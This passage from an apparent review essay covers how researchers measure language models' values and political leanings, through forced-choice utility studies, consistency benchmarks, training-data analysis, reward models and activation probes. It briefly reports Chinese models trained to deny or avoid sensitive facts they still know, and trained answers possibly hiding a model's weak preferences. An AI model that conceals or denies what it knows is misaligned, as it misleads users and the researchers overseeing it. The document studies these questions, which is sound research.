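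Khan and colleagues found similar instability in a task that didn't mention opinions. They had GPT-4o rewrite job applicants' cover letters in six pairs of contrasting cultural styles, such as individualist and collectivist, and asked the models which version they preferred. Asking for reasons before the rating changed the results significantly on three of the six pairs, and so did asking the model to answer as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Giving reasons may well improve a judgement, so that change isn't necessarily a fault, but a tester who reports "the model's preference" has to say which procedure produced it.

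### Forced choices and the value of a life

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) provide the best-known evidence on the other side in *Utility Engineering*. They argue that models have coherent value systems and aren't merely parroting opinions. The team repeatedly asked 23 models which of two possible events they would prefer, rather than whether they agreed with a statement. The pairs were drawn from 500 descriptions of events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. Models had to answer "A" or "B", and the team also swapped the order of each pair so that a model that always said "A" would count as indifferent instead of appearing to have a preference.

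They then looked for a single ranking that would explain the choices. Each event *x* gets an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), which allows for inconsistent answers, and the probability of preferring *x* to *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ( (μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*)) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If two events have utilities of 1 and 0 and variances of 0.5 each, for example, the model should choose the better one 84% of the time. A good fit means that the choices are close to what one ranking would produce.

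The fit improved as models became more capable. The largest models rarely had circular preferences, such as preferring *x* to *y*, *y* to *z* and *z* to *x*. Less than 1% of the triples sampled were circular, compared with the 25% expected from coin flips. The team also reports that training a model to match the preferences of a citizens' assembly reduced its political bias, including in new scenarios.

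Later work supports the finding of coherence. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives (2026)* fitted rankings to the choices of seven newer models. These rankings correctly predicted an average of 94% of the choices left out of the fitting, and 92% of those about policy outcomes. *AI Revealed Preferences (2026)* again found that coherence rises with capability, this time in models' choices between tasks. It is a separate question whether these rankings guide what models do elsewhere.

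Mazeika and colleagues' most striking claim was that GPT-4o valued lives in the United States well below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. Khan and colleagues suspected that forcing the model to choose had produced this result. They asked GPT-4o about every pair of the 11 countries in the original analysis, in both orders and three times over. On a four-point scale with no middle option, the model again favoured some countries over others. When they added a fifth option, "No preference", GPT-4o chose it for every pair.

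The re-test covered only one model and one topic, and it averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates as the original study had. It doesn't affect the finding that models' choices are mostly free of cycles. But it does undermine the step from "the model picks Pakistan when it has to pick" to "the model values a Pakistani life more". Somebody who has to choose between two equally good job candidates may go by alphabetical order every time. Their choices would be consistent but wouldn't show whom they value more.

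The neutral answers are ambiguous too. GPT-4o may treat lives equally, or post-training may have taught it to say "No preference" when somebody compares nationalities. In the second case, a forced choice could expose a weak preference that the trained answer usually hides. A tester could check by offering ten lives in one country against eleven in another. A model that valued lives equally should always choose the eleven, while one with a real national preference would sometimes choose the ten, even with a neutral option available.

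### Arguing both sides, and other distractions

Users rarely ask models to fill in surveys. They are more likely to ask for help with one side of an argument, and *VAL-Bench* (Gupta, O'Shea and Barez, 2025) tests models on such requests. It uses about 115,000 pairs of opposing prompts extracted from Wikipedia's sections on controversies. In one pair, the model has to explain why it believes that sweatshops are a net negative for workers and, in a separate prompt, why it believes they are a necessary and even beneficial part of development.

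A second model compares the two responses and scores them from −2, for complete disagreement with each other, to 2, for complete agreement. The average *s* becomes a percentage:

consistency = 100 × (*s* + 2) / 4.

Claude Sonnet 4 scored 68 and a base model scored 7. GPT-5-chat scored 19.5, which corresponds to an average of about −1.2 and means that it mostly argued for whichever side the prompt requested. The scale is narrower than it looks, because the judging model gave only 82 to pairs of responses that the researchers had designed to be fully consistent.

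Refusals complicate the comparison because refusing both prompts counts as complete agreement. Claude Haiku 3.5 scored 69 partly because it refused both prompts in 15% of pairs. Sonnet 4 did so in only 2%, but in nearly a quarter of its responses it said it lacked the information to answer. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect. It raised the score of Alibaba's largest Qwen3 model from 43 to 57 and left Sonnet 4's unchanged, while the reasoning models o4-mini and R1 scored only 12 and 13.

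GPT-5-chat's low score may mostly measure its willingness to write what users ask for, rather than a lack of values, because the testers asked it for a one-sided case. A pupil in a debating club may argue both for and against sweatshops because the teacher assigned the sides, and still have a firm opinion about them. A persuasive paragraph beginning "I believe" is poor evidence of a model's view if the tester told the model what to believe.

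Irrelevant details can also change a model's judgement. Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, put short stories about things like a pleasant picnic or a foul smell before moral dilemmas. In dilemmas where both actions broke a moral rule, the stories changed the probability of choosing a given action by an average of 10 to 21 percentage points, depending on the model. When the model had to judge whether somebody's behaviour in an everyday situation was good, acceptable or wrong, the average change reached 48 points.

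The models were mostly small, and the effects were weaker in GPT-4.1, the only large commercial model tested. The unpleasantness of a story was often not the main cause. In dilemmas with a clearly right answer, unpleasant stories made the moral choice up to 30 points less likely than no story did, but at most 9 points less likely than a neutral story did. Most of the largest drop therefore came from adding any story at all. People can be swayed in similar ways. Shaw and colleagues mention experiments in which the smell of cinnamon rolls made people more helpful and the noise of a lawnmower made them less so.

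A model's values should lead it to change some verdicts when the facts change. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, Sauter and Schirmer (2026) changed facts that might matter morally. In one dilemma, the only way to save a gang's hostages is to kill its leader, and in the altered version, the hostages are the decision-maker's family. Across 22 models, most such changes made breaking the rule 5 to 15 points more likely. In a small survey, people's choices shifted by 8 to 12 points on average. To limit the effects of wording, Sauter and Schirmer put each dilemma in three question formats and both orders of the options, ten times each, and averaged the 60 answers. Testers need a procedure like this to tell whether a model responded to the family relationship or to the added wording.

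The length of the answer also matters. In *Do Language Models Think Consistently?*, Nair and Wang (2026) compared the values that five small models favoured in brief reactions with those they expressed in long answers, and found only a weak correlation. Long answers with different numbers of arguments agreed with each other about as poorly. Larger models may be more consistent, but a one-word "true" from these five would have been a poor guide to the values in their long answers.

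### Why the lean outlasts the single answer

Defenders of questionnaires can reply that models' political leanings usually keep the same direction when the question is worded differently. In Röttger and colleagues' experiment, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the Political Compass under all ten wordings. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (Bernardelle, Civelli and colleagues, 2025) uses the Political Compass partly because David Rozado found in 2024 that models' political biases were consistent in direction.

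The largest body of evidence for this reply is in Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, whose latest version covers 43 models, many from 2026. The team asked models to answer 46 policy questions from a large US election survey as if they were voters, and placed the models on the same left–right scale as 60,000 real respondents. Every model they placed fell on the Democratic side.

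They then reworded the instruction, for example by replacing "pretend you are a U.S. voter" with "imagine", and added questions from a second survey, for a total of 92. They measured agreement between the two sets of answers with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged about 0.7 for the 33 models that usually took a position, and stayed at about 0.7 when they dropped the voter role entirely. When instructed to answer as a language model, several models stopped taking sides, but kappa was still above 0.6 for those that continued.

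Aldahoul and colleagues call the positions "essentially invariant" to the wording, which slightly overstates their stability. For a model that supports half the policies and opposes the other half, a kappa of 0.7 means that about 85% of its answers stay the same, while the other 14 of 92 change because of a word or two in the instruction.

A model's overall lean can be consistent even when its individual answers are not. If a model gives the left-leaning answer to each of the 62 Political Compass statements with a probability of 0.65, independently of the others, each answer will lean right about a third of the time, but left-leaning answers will be in the majority in about 99% of runs. Averaging only removes independent errors, though. Acquiescence pushes every answer towards "agree", so asking more questions doesn't help unless agreement favours the left on some statements and the right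 on others.

Comparisons between models are less certain than the lean they share. Aldahoul and colleagues also had models vote on 1,221 bills as members of Congress. GLM 5 Turbo, a Chinese model, was among the most conservative models as a legislator but among the most liberal as a voter. The change in role and the change in questions may both have contributed. A ranking of the most left-wing chatbots could therefore change a great deal with the choice of test, even if every chatbot stayed left of the typical Republican.

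### What a stable answer rules out

A stable verdict is mainly evidence that the verdict isn't an artefact of the test. Suppose again that each of the five explanations of a "true" verdict starts at 20%, and that the model takes the same side across twenty rewordings, half of them negated. The chance of this might be 0.9 if the model has the value, 0.9 for a factual belief, 0.6 for a text pattern, 0.8 for a persona or policy, and 0.05 for an artefact. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on the exact figures. The artefact falls from 20% to under 2%, while the value rises only to 28%, because a stable answer is also likely under the other three explanations.

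Unstable answers are likewise limited evidence that a model lacks a value. Röttger and colleagues found that the contradictions were concentrated in some statements, and that on others the models gave the same opinion however the question was worded. A model could have settled views on some topics and none on others, as many people do. If its answer about a claim changes whenever the options are reordered, it probably has no view on that claim.

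A memorised opinion can be just as stable as a value. Both Röttger and colleagues and Aldahoul and colleagues reworded the instruction around each political statement but not the statement itself. The Political Compass is on a public website, so its statements, and people's arguments about them, may well be in the training text. If a model has learned that a certain reply usually follows "the freer the market, the freer the people", rewording the instruction is unlikely to change the reply. *Is your LLM an Agressive Narcissist with Depression? (2026)*, which found fairly stable psychological profiles in models, acknowledges that the profiles may reflect common patterns of language and that stable answers need not come from stable internal states.

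Too much consistency can even count against a value. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, gave four small models 143 questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of beliefs. When one of the models, Mistral, explained its reasoning, how closely its answers matched the American averages depended heavily on how its words were chosen. When they were drawn at random according to their probabilities, its answers were about as close to those averages as another Western country's. When it always used the most probable next word, its answers were further away than Iran's.

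Libovický also measured how strongly answers to different questions were correlated. People who want religion to have a larger role in society, for instance, are only somewhat more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Under the procedure that best matched the American averages, Mistral's answers were much more strongly correlated than real people's. This is roughly what one would expect from a model reproducing types of people, such as the religious traditionalist or the left-leaning columnist, whose opinions fit together more consistently than those of real people.

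## Do the verdicts come from the training text or from later training?

Language models' political answers mostly lean the same way however testers word the instructions, so the lean isn't only an artefact of the test. A model could have picked it up in pre-training, when it learned to predict text, or in post-training. If the model is repeating a pattern in its training text, that text should lean the same way, and base models should already show the lean. If the model was trained to follow a policy for answering such questions, the lean should appear only after post-training. A value or a factual belief could come from either stage, so knowing when the lean appeared can rule out some explanations but can't show which one is right.

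### Popular mistakes

The clearest early evidence that models repeat what people write came from questions about plain facts. For *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) wrote 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a popular misconception. They expected models to make the same mistakes, and called a false answer an "imitative falsehood" if the training text made it likely. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest version of GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest answered "You smash a mirror", which is true but uninformative.

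The best version of GPT-3 answered truthfully 58% of the time, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. Larger models generally did worse. The largest model in the GPT-Neo/J family was 17% less truthful than a model 60 times smaller.

Lin and colleagues had kept 437 of the questions because GPT-3 tended to get them wrong, so GPT-3 was likely to score low. But GPT-Neo/J, which they hadn't used to choose questions, showed the same trend. When they changed one to three words in questions to turn them into ordinary trivia, the larger models did better than the smaller ones. Rewording the original questions made little difference. The larger models could evidently handle questions of this form, and had learned the superstitions better.

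Both the scores and the test are now dated. *HalluLens (2025)* warns that some of the test's reference answers are wrong or out of date. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems (2026)* mentions evidence of contamination, meaning that test questions have ended up in training text, so a newer model may do well because it has read the answers. Lin and colleagues have since revised the test. *DISCO (2025)* describes a 791-question version that omits the outdated questions and has the model choose between one correct and one incorrect answer.

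A model may also be able to guess which answer is true from the style of the answers. For example, a sentence that debunks a myth often contains "not", while the myth usually doesn't. *Judging by the Cover (2026)* tries to remove such clues, and its instructions for writing new false answers even specify the number of negations and hedges.

The truth affects a base model's answer only as far as it affects what people write. This imitation is harder to detect with contested claims. The answer about the mirror is obviously wrong, but if a model repeats the most common opinion about whether a $15 minimum wage would reduce teenage employment, its answer may look just like one based on the studies.

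### How far the training text leans

Researchers can compare a model's opinions with those in its training text only if the model's training data is open. In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) studied three model families with open data, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia, which they chose because their training data didn't overlap. The current version of the paper covers four pre-training datasets and two post-training datasets. The team analysed between about 145,000 and 474,000 documents from each dataset, using two other language models to classify them as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral.

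Only about 5% of the pre-training documents and 2.5% of the post-training documents took a side. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset. The ratio was lowest, at 1.7 to 1, in the filtered text that OLMo 3 was given late in pre-training, and highest, at 6.3 to 1 (3,289 documents to 523), in the example answers used for its post-training.

When tested on news articles that people had labelled, the sorting missed 41% of the left-leaning ones and 25% of the right-leaning ones, so the real imbalance may be larger. Ceron and colleagues also found that, among the politically slanted documents they could match to a list of 94 popular US news outlets, 80–86% came from left-leaning outlets. But 74 of the 94 outlets (79%) were left-leaning, so the datasets may largely reflect the news available online.

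The team then compared the text with the models' answers on eight broad policy issues, such as the welfare state, migration and the environment. To score the text on an issue, they counted the documents that supported a policy, *S*, and those that opposed it, *O*:

stance = (*S* − *O*) / (*S* + *O*).

In the sample of Falcon's training text, for example, 658 documents supported a larger welfare state and 310 opposed it, which gives a stance of (658 − 310) / 968, or 0.36. For free-market economic policy, 397 documents were supportive and 1,153 were opposed, which gives −0.49.

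The study scored the models on 239 statements from voting advice websites in seven European countries. Each statement had six versions, including three paraphrases, a negation and one with the opposite meaning. The team combined each version with 12 different instructions and collected 30 answers to each combination, or 2,160 per statement. This guards much better against acquiescence and memorised replies than rewording only the instruction.

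The models' stances correlated strongly with those in the text. The correlation *r*, which is 1 when two sets of scores rise and fall exactly together, averaged 0.88 over seven pairings of a model with a dataset, five of which involved versions of OLMo 3. Pythia's correlation was only 0.66, which wasn't statistically significant, and many of its answers were unusable.

### What a correlation over eight issues can show

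With only eight points, even a high correlation is imprecise. Falcon's was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The square of the correlation is the share of the variation in one set of scores that a straight-line relationship with the other accounts for. Falcon's interval is compatible with a share anywhere from about a fifth to nearly all.

The way the issues are scored also makes a high correlation easy to get. A left-leaning stance has a positive score on four issues, such as welfare, and a negative score on the other four, such as restricting migration. If a dataset and a model both leaned left on every issue, by either 0.3 or 0.5, and the size of the lean in the text were unrelated to its size in the model, the correlation would still be 0.94, because their scores would have the same sign on every issue.

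Some evidence suggests a closer match. Law and order had the weakest stance in most of the datasets, and most of the models had weak views on it too. But the stances in the four pre-training datasets are also similar to one another, with an average correlation of 0.96, so Falcon's answers would probably match Pythia's training text almost as well as its own. The results therefore can't show that a model follows its own training text rather than opinions common in English-language text generally.

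*r* also doesn't measure how far a model leans, because the correlation would be the same if all of the model's stances were twice as strong. The stances in the text and the model may match because both reflect something else, such as facts that writers know and models learn. Ceron and colleagues call their result associative, not causal. To test for a cause, researchers would have to train copies of one model on text with different political balances and check whether the copies' verdicts differed accordingly.

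OLMo 3's base model already leaned in the same direction as the later versions, which is hard to explain if the lean comes entirely from an answering policy learned in post-training. The base model's stances had a correlation of about 0.91 with its training text, compared with 0.96 after the first stage of post-training. However, this evidence comes from only one model family, and base models often fail to give a usable answer. OLMo 3's base model had no statistically significant stance on two of the eight issues.

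Other work suggests that post-training plays a larger role. *Only a Little to the Left (2025)* found that base models were close to neutral overall and that training them to follow instructions moved them significantly to the left. Shibani Santurkar and colleagues had earlier found that base models tended to lean right. These findings are less contradictory than they look, because a high correlation is compatible with a very small lean. A base model has no default persona, so its answers may average out near the middle. If the training text links helpful, well-informed assistants with mildly left-leaning opinions, making the Assistant the default persona could strengthen the lean without anyone intending it.

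### Rewarding plain facts

Post-training usually rewards several qualities at once, including helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness, so it is hard to know which of them affects a model's politics. Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) isolated truthfulness by training reward models only on true and false answers (*On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*).

Developers usually train a reward model by showing it a better and a worse answer. The difference between the scores it gives them determines the probability that the first is better:

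P(first is better) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂)).

For example, a difference of 1 gives a probability of 73%. Training adjusts the model to give the better answers higher probabilities, and here the better answer was always the true one.

The true and false answers came from four sources: TruthfulQA, claims drawn from Wikipedia (FEVER), school-style science questions (SciQ), and 4,000 simple facts and falsehoods that the team generated with GPT-4 and Gemini. The team trained base Pythia models of three sizes on each source and repeated each of the 12 combinations five times with different training examples.

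They then had the reward models score TwinViews, a set of 13,855 pairs of left- and right-leaning statements written by GPT-3.5 and matched by topic. In one pair, the left-leaning statement is for more regulation of business to protect consumers and the environment, and the right-leaning one is for less regulation to promote innovation and growth. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations. The gap was usually wider for larger models.

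Twelve independent coin tosses would put 11 or more results on the same side only 0.6% of the time, but these 12 combinations weren't independent, because they all started from Pythia models trained on the same text, the Pile. Ceron and colleagues later found about 2.5 left-leaning documents in the Pile for every right-leaning one. The experiment is therefore good evidence about Pythia but much weaker evidence about language models in general.

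Fulay and colleagues also scored the statements with three existing reward models trained on people's preferences between answers. All three favoured the left-leaning statements.

### Why would facts favour one side?

Explicit political content in the lists of facts can't account for much of the lean. Fulay and colleagues searched the lists for political keywords and read the matches. They found political content in about 2% of TruthfulQA and less than 1% of the other sources. This content included 35 science questions about climate change, one of which asked what was mainly to blame for recent warming, with "human actions" as the answer. Before training the models, they removed what the keyword search had found. A second search with GPT-3.5 also found very little.

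Style might also explain the political lean. If false answers and right-leaning statements contained "not" more often than true answers and left-leaning statements, a reward model could learn to mark "not" down and would appear to have a political preference. To test this, the team trained an n-gram model, a very simple model that uses only runs of one to three words. For the GPT-4 and Gemini facts, it leaned the same way as the Pythia models, so wording alone could explain those results. This casts doubt on three of the 12 combinations. For the other three sources, the n-gram model's scores had no clear relation to political lean.

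However, an n-gram model can't detect every difference of style, and would miss a consistently calm or generous tone. The left-leaning and right-leaning political statements may also not be evenly matched. A small model gave the left-leaning statements an average probability of 0.81 of being liberal, but gave the right-leaning ones only 0.65 of being conservative. One right-leaning statement defended parents' freedom to choose an early education that fits their values, in language more typical of the left. GPT-3.5 may have written one side's case better than the other's.

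Perhaps the reward models had learned to recognise truth, and more of the left-leaning statements were true. Many partisan statements include factual claims. In one TwinViews pair, the left-leaning statement is that clean energy investment will create jobs, and the right-leaning one is that subsidies distort the market. A model that scored such statements on factual accuracy could favour one side without having a political preference.

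The results by topic fit this explanation poorly. Fulay and colleagues estimated an overall effect of political side and an adjustment for each topic. The table shows their sum for each topic, and a positive number means that the right-leaning statements scored higher. The two columns use different scales, so the numbers are only comparable within a column.

| Topic | Reward models trained on facts | Reward models trained on preferences |
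|---|---|---|
| Labour unions | −0.23 | −0.67 |
| Renewable energy | −0.11 | −0.86 |
| Climate change | −0.07 | −1.37 |
| Minimum wage | −0.01 | −0.60 |
| Taxation | +0.03 | +0.13 |
| Death penalty | +0.15 | −0.48 |

If facts caused the left lean, the models trained on facts should lean furthest left on climate change, where scientists have settled more of what the two parties dispute. But they leaned more than three times as far left on labour unions, where much of the disagreement is about values. They preferred the right-leaning statements on taxation and the death penalty, and showed almost no lean on the minimum wage. It would be odd if the facts supported unions, the death penalty and lower taxes all at once.

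Associations from pre-training seem to me too convenient to accept without direct evidence, but they fit better.

Reference works, textbooks and news reports may share a tone and vocabulary with left-leaning writing more often than with right-leaning writing. A model trained to reward true statements could then partly learn to reward text that resembles an encyclopedia. This would explain a lean that has little to do with how factual a topic is, but it doesn't predict on which topics the lean should reverse. A useful control would be to train the same models to prefer false answers. If they still favoured the left-leaning statements, the lean would have little to do with truth.

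The nearest follow-ups support parts of this account. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* concludes that reward models carry over biases from the models they are built from. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) gave models the Wahl-O-Mat, a German questionnaire that matches voters with parties, and found that larger models were closer to left-leaning parties. But *Only a Little to the Left* found that size had little effect among open models trained to follow instructions. Even a consistent effect of size would be ambiguous, since larger models learn both more facts and more of the associations in their training text.

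None of this shows that the reward models had values. They only score text, so they have no other behaviour that could show the same preference. Their lean matters because developers use reward models to train assistants, which could acquire it.

### What developers now train for

If making models helpful and honest inevitably made them lean left, developers could do little about it. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) argues for a link of this kind. A test from October 2026 doesn't fit this argument well. Researchers asked two models whom to vote for in nearly 500 US races and told them to name one candidate, according to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), relaying a TechCrunch report. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol chose the Democrat in 97% of its answers, and Grok 4.7 chose the Republican in 92%.

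Grok's choices may not come from its training alone. Both models searched the web, and Grok's search results included a Christian conservative voter guide for 39% of its answers. Still, a popular assistant can clearly favour the right, so what developers choose to do after pre-training, or which sources they have a model consult, can outweigh left-leaning pre-training text.

Most large developers now say that they want neither result. They also face political pressure from the Trump administration's campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). Anthropic has published the most detail about its training. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) explains that the company rewards its model, Claude, for answers that fit a list of written character traits. One trait is to answer so that nobody could identify Claude as conservative or liberal. Another is to avoid giving personal opinions on subjects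 such as abortion and gun control. Claude also receives instructions about neutrality at the start of each conversation in Anthropic's own app.

To test the result, Anthropic used 1,350 pairs of requests from opposite political sides, such as one for an essay defending Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay defending the Republican alternative. Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the six models tested, judged whether the two answers were equally helpful and well supported. Using Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5 as judges gave broadly similar results. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) reports 95% for Opus 4.7 and 96% for Sonnet 4.6. The Stochastic Parrot's *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026) reports 99% for the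 current Claude 5.5 models.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) instead measures bias in models' answers to about 500 questions. The questions cover 100 topics, each asked about from five political positions ranging from angry liberal to angry conservative. A model marks the answers down for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, covering one side more fully, refusing without good reason, and presenting political opinions as the model's own. GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Bias appeared mainly in answers to the angry questions, and more with the liberal ones than the conservative ones. That could be a remnant of the lean, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative. OpenAI's *Election information and safeguards in 2026* (2026) repeats the company's aim of keeping ChatGPT's answers politically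 neutral.

Outside tests disagree about how well this works. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports on about 148,000 texts that six models wrote about 107 Swedish political issues. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, GPT wrote mostly neutral texts, and only Grok stood out. But in a Washington Post test reprinted by Jewish World Review, the model behind ChatGPT answered nearly every question with only left-leaning arguments, while Gemini mostly gave both sides. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a study in which more than 10,000 Americans rated answers from 24 models. On 18 of 30 questions, both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models as leaning left.

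The tests differ in country, task and definition of neutrality. The middle of Swedish politics may look left-leaning to an American, and an accurate answer can seem slanted if the facts favour one party's position.

### What a balanced answer leaves open

Anthropic's test of even-handedness measures whether a model treats two opposing requests alike. A model with strong political values could still get full marks by writing equally good essays for both sides, so a high score doesn't show that the model has no preference between them.

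Training a model not to express opinions also removes the evidence that a tester would look for. If a developer rewards a model for answers that don't identify it as liberal or conservative, a successfully trained model will give similar answers whether or not it has a leaning. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after such training a model with a value that favours the low-paid gives a balanced answer about the minimum wage 95% of the time, and a model without that value does so 98% of the time. A balanced answer then lowers the probability that the model has the value from 50% to 49%.

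GPT-6.1 Sol's 97% for Democrats shows that a lean can stay hidden until someone forces a choice. OpenAI objected that the researchers had used its interface for developers, which doesn't reflect what people see in ChatGPT. People also rarely ask a model whom or what to vote for. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) estimates that they do so in about 0.01% of US conversations with Claude. As with GPT-4o's choices between countries, forcing a choice can make a very slight preference look strong. But the choices were far from random, since GPT chose the Democrat even in 57 of 67 heavily Republican districts.

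Refusals are also weak evidence that a value is absent, because post-training may have taught the model to stay out of politics. Training can even lead a model to give answers that contradict plain facts it knows. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* describes Chinese models that were trained to deny or avoid politically sensitive facts but can still sometimes report them correctly. Whether such training also changes what researchers can read from a model's activations is a separate question.

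Even-handedness could also be a value in its own right. One trait Anthropic trains for refers to a "core value" of leaving people free to make their own political choices. If the training worked as intended, a balanced answer about the minimum wage would express that value, but a model following only a narrow rule about political topics would give the same answer. The two models should differ on tasks unrelated to politics, such as summarising a quarrel between two neighbours over a fence.

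## Can a probe trained on plain facts be trusted on value claims?

A model trained to give balanced answers about politics may still lean to one side without its answers showing it. Researchers can try to detect such a lean by fitting a probe to the model's activations on plain facts, such as which country a city is in, and then using it to score contested claims. Such probes now separate simple true statements from false ones very well, but it is much less clear what a high score for "raising the pay of the worst-paid matters more than protecting profits" would mean.

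### From a sentence to a score

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new list of activations for each token, often thousands of numbers long. Researchers usually read truth from these numbers in four steps:

1. They collect statements with known answers, such as "The city of Paris is in France" (true) and "The city of Chicago is in Canada" (false).
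2. They run each statement through the model and record the activations over its last token at one layer.
3. They fit a probe that turns the recorded numbers into a score between 0 and 1.
4. They test the probe on new statements, preferably about a different subject.

They use the last token because these models process each token using only that token and the ones before it, so the activations over "Paris" can't reflect the later word "France". Marks and Tegmark (2023) tested this choice in *The Geometry of Truth*. They gave a Llama 2 model two labelled examples followed by the false statement about Chicago. Then they replaced the model's activations, one token and one layer at a time, with those from the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago. Replacing the activations over the end of the statement made the model more likely to answer "TRUE".

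The simplest probe is the difference of means. It averages the activations of the true statements (μ_true) and of the false ones (μ_false), and draws a line from one average to the other:

θ = μ_true − μ_false

*p*(*x*) = σ(θ · *x*), with σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^−*z*)

Here *x* is the list of a statement's activations, and θ · *x* means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. The function σ maps the total to a number between 0 and 1.

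Logistic regression uses a similar formula, *p*(*x*) = σ(*w* · *x* + *b*), but finds the direction *w* and the offset *b* by trial and adjustment. With *y* = 1 for a true statement and *y* = 0 for a false one, it minimises the average of

−[ *y* log *p*(*x*) + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*(*x*)) ],

which penalises confident mistakes most heavily.

An invented example with two activations shows how the methods can disagree. Suppose truth raises the first activation and familiar wording raises both. The true statements average (2, 0) and the false ones (−2, 0), so θ = (4, 0). Logistic regression instead finds the direction (1, −1), because subtracting the second activation from the first cancels the effect of familiarity. The table uses *w* = (1, −1) and *b* = 0. Further training would lengthen *w* and make the scores more extreme, but wouldn't change how any statement is classified.

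| Statement | Activations | Difference of means | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| True, familiar wording | (3, 1) | over 99% | 88% |
| True, unfamiliar wording | (1, −1) | 98% | 88% |
| False, familiar wording | (−1, 1) | 2% | 12% |
| False, unfamiliar wording | (−3, −1) | under 1% | 12% |
| Value claim | (1, 2) | 98% | 27% |

Both probes get all four facts right, so no test on similar facts could show which one to trust on the value claim. Marks and Tegmark use a similar case to argue for the difference-of-means probe. In their experiments, it generalised as well as other probes, and changing activations along its direction affected the model's output more than using the other probes' directions did. That is a good reason to prefer it for facts, but they deliberately used only simple, uncontroversial statements.

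### Searching for truth without labels

Both of these probes need agreed labels, so they can't be fitted directly to value claims. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), which needs no labels. CCS relies on the fact that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

CCS turns each question into a pair of texts, one answered "Yes" (*x*⁺) and one answered "No" (*x*⁻). It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from every "Yes" text and the average "No" activations from every "No" text, so that the probe can't simply detect the final word. It then looks for a probe that minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all the pairs:

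consistency = [ *p*(*x*⁺) − (1 − *p*(*x*⁻)) ]²

confidence = min{ *p*(*x*⁺), *p*(*x*⁻) }²

The consistency term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always returned 0.5 would satisfy this term, so the confidence term pushes one of the probabilities towards zero. For example, if a probe gives "Yes" 0.9 and "No" 0.2, the terms are 0.01 and 0.04, for a total of 0.05. A probe that gave both 0.5 would score 0 and 0.25, a worse total. The final score averages the "Yes" probability and one minus the "No" probability, ½[0.9 + (1 − 0.2)] = 0.85.

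Burns and colleagues found that CCS was 71.2% accurate, averaged over five models, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers. Logistic regression trained with labels reached 83.7%. When the team put wrongly answered questions before the real one, the accuracy of the model UnifiedQA's own answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, but CCS stayed above 80%. The activations seemed to contain the right answer even when the output didn't. CCS was much less accurate on GPT-J (61.7%), the only model tested with the same basic design as today's chatbots.

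CCS also doesn't identify which end of its direction means "true". Burns and colleagues tried both and kept the more accurate one, so the method could never score below 50%. A tester could use known facts to choose the end for value claims, but would have to assume that the same end means "true" for both kinds of claim.

### Why a model would track truth at all

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, suggest that marking sentences as true or false helps a model predict text, because true statements tend to occur near other true ones. For example, a page that calls the moon landing a hoax is more likely than most to also say that the earth is flat. They checked this on 2,913 news articles in which annotators had marked whether each event really happened. About 2% of the mentions that the annotators were sure about described something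 that hadn't happened, and two such mentions appeared in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict.

The team then trained a tiny model on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "capital of France, Paris, Churchill's nationality, British". With probability ρ both attributes were correct, and otherwise both were random. If the first was wrong, the model could do better by not betting on the correct answer for the second. When there are many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is truthful saves

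*H*(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

bits on the second prediction. The saving is 1 bit if half of the sequences are truthful but only 0.08 bits if 99% are. Even at 99%, a truth direction appeared. The model memorised the attributes within about 1,000 batches of training data, and began to separate true from false sequences after about 7,500.

The model compared the attribute in the text with the one it had memorised. The two entered the calculation with opposite signs, so they cancelled when they matched and left smaller activations. A later step rescaled all activations to the same overall size, which turned the difference in size into one that a simple probe could detect.

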